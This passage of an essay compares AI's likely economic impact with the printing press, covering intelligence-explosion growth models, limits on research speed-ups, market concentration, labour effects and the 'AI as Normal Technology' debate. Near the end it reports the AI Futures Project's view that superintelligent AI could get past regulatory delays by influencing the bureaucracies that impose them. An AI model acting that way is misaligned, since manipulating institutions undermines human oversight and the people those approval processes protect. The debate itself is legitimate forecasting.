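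In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI also solved a problem outside AI research. It took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem in mathematics on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) quotes Patel, who describes this result and argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields people can check the answers and persistence in combining known ideas gets results.

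Growth theory offers a simple way to describe what could follow:

growth rate of AI capability = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of capability, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as capability rises. When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

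growth rate of AI capability = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come faster. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 71% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 40 months. If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 75 years.

Many people in the field expect something like the fast case. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning of an "intelligence explosion" if companies automate AI research. Anthropic's Jack Clark reluctantly concluded in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI research will be automated from end to end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of technological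 progress compressed into a decade. The same tenfold compression would shorten printing's 145-year wait to less than 15 years.

The main objection is that research needs more than thinking. It also needs computing power for experiments, money and data from the real world. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

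If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 4.8. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speedup would be only 5. The maximum rises to 20 if AI does 95% of the work and to 100 if it does 99%, so the argument depends heavily on how close AI comes to doing everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at leading companies, but only some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming.

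The evidence on acceleration is mixed. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that there was no sign of it, that AI could automate only short stretches of research, and that further progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found acceleration, but also found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. In its independent assessment of Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. That assessment is the best evidence for the feedback so far, although it relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

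Surveys of AI companies' staff are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers METR studied had wrongly thought AI was saving them time.

Faster AI research also might not affect the economy quickly. Williams (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon improve itself from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball suggests that AI research could accelerate dramatically without most of the public noticing, at least at first.

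### A different economy

Much of printing's benefit went into population growth, whereas in modern countries more of a similar benefit would go into higher incomes. Forecasters therefore have to roughly halve printing's growth figures, as in Cantoni's example, before applying them to AI.

Part of printing's measured 145-year delay may reflect poor records. If a technology had added 0.5 percentage points a year to English productivity growth for twenty years before 1600, it would have raised average growth between 1250 and 1600 by only 0.03 points, well within the margin of error of 0.1. Modern national accounts would probably reveal such a boost within a few years.

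Capital also moves more easily today. Early printers had to find a local merchant willing to lend, while AI companies raise money from investors around the world, which lets them build faster.

However, steady productivity growth makes AI's effect harder to spot than printing's. Productivity hardly grew in 1500, so any lasting rise would have stood out. Today it already grows by about 2% a year, partly because of earlier technologies such as computers. If AI merely replaces them as the main source of growth, it could be very important without raising the overall growth rate.

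### Hundreds of printers and a few AI developers

Thousands of small firms printed Europe's books, whereas Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three AI laboratories becoming an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

Competition between printers drove book prices down. An AI market with few sellers might lack that pressure, which could reduce the benefit to users. The developers' profits would still count as income, but mostly in their home countries.

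Although there were many printing firms, books were so costly to transport that many cities had a local monopoly. Most AI users, by contrast, can choose between several developers, and so far AI prices have fallen much faster than book prices did. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals, especially governments, can match the leading models within months. If so, a developer with a more capable model can control prices only briefly.

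Concentration also affects speed. A developer can release a new model to customers everywhere on the same day, and use it for its own research first. But a government can restrict a few large companies more easily than it could have policed thousands of printers.

AI has no equivalent of a city with a press, which is a harder problem for the forecast. The growth advantage Dittmar found in those cities came from having a printer nearby, which helped local merchants and attracted migrants. Most AI users live far from the data centre that serves them, so there is little reason to expect places with data centres to gain the same advantage.

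### Scribes and office workers

Printing threatened very few jobs. Scribes produced roughly 50,000 books in an average year of the fifteenth century. At thirty working days per copy, that took 1.5 million days, or the full-time work of about 5,800 people, less than 0.01% of Western Europe's population. Even if the true share were ten times as large, it would be far below the 45% of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs.

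Because more workers are affected, a larger gain is possible, but only if those who lose work find something else useful to do. The delay could also be longer, because more people have a reason to resist. Narayanan warns that accepting AI as a replacement for much of people's work would strengthen the political backlash against AI.

Exposure to AI doesn't always reduce employment. In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists and said hospitals should stop training them, but the number of radiologists has grown. Narayanan adds that AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. When a service becomes cheaper, people often buy more of it. However, fewer young people now work in the industries most exposed to AI, so these examples aren't conclusive.

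### "AI as Normal Technology"

Despite these differences, organisations, skills, laws and trust still change more slowly than software. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a forecast on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into stages, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each one.

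| Stage | Example in software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | People build simple apps with AI | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. He compares it to the roughly 40 years factory owners took to reorganise around electricity.

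Feedback from real use also takes time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years to develop because they had to learn on real roads. The article also gives the counter-argument that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs. Factories had to change to suit the electric motor, but an AI agent might fit into an office much as a new employee does.

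The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The group also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group argues that the cars took so long to develop because AI learned inefficiently from data, which could improve.

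In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that making a product available doesn't mean people will use it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors come from different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

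In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), the two groups agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI without long experience of real-world use.

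They jointly predicted that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes solution cast doubt on that prediction more than two years before that date. The solution fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where answers can be checked, but it weakens his July 2026 claim that language models were nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity.

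Another critique, the essay *AI is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, objects to the choice of reference class. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. This is a sound objection to forecasting from the early years alone, because slow initial growth could precede either a gradual transition or one that accelerates later.

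The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but not the argument about risk. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the two arguments are separate, since an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. The long delays in the history of technology are therefore evidence about economic benefits, but offer little reassurance about misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. They still expect external limits to hold. A new medical treatment, for example, can require 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent AI could help overcome such obstacles, including by influencing the bureaucracies that impose them. Such influence may shorten an approval process,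 but trials would still have to wait for patients' diseases to progress.

### Which differences matter most?

The most important difference is feedback, which could shorten the delay so much that no historical lag would be a useful guide. The second is AI's ability to carry out tasks, which multiplies the share of the economy within reach by 25 to 170. The third is rapid improvement. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the TFP gain by 2030 is about 19 times larger in the extreme case than in the modest one, mostly because AI can do more of the work at a lower cost.

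The economic setting comes next. It changes how to convert and measure printing's effect, but a forecaster can partly correct for that. The effect on labour overlaps with AI's ability to carry out tasks and mainly adds the possibility of resistance. Market structure comes last, because competition has so far brought prices down quickly.

| Difference | Main change to the forecast | What would show that it matters |
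|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Faster, larger and sooner | AI progress keeps accelerating even when spending on computing power and research staff does not |
| Carrying out tasks | Larger | Software teams with AI more than double their finished work, without lower quality or more staff |
| Rapid improvement | Larger, perhaps sooner | A general assistant works reliably without special setup, which Narayanan has said would change his assessment, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* |
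| Economic setting | Different units, earlier detection | Productivity in industries that use AI heavily pulls steadily ahead of other industries |
| Labour | Larger, but with more resistance | Employment in exposed occupations falls at all ages while their output grows |
| Market structure | Smaller gains for users | The price of a given level of AI performance stops falling as developers leave the market |
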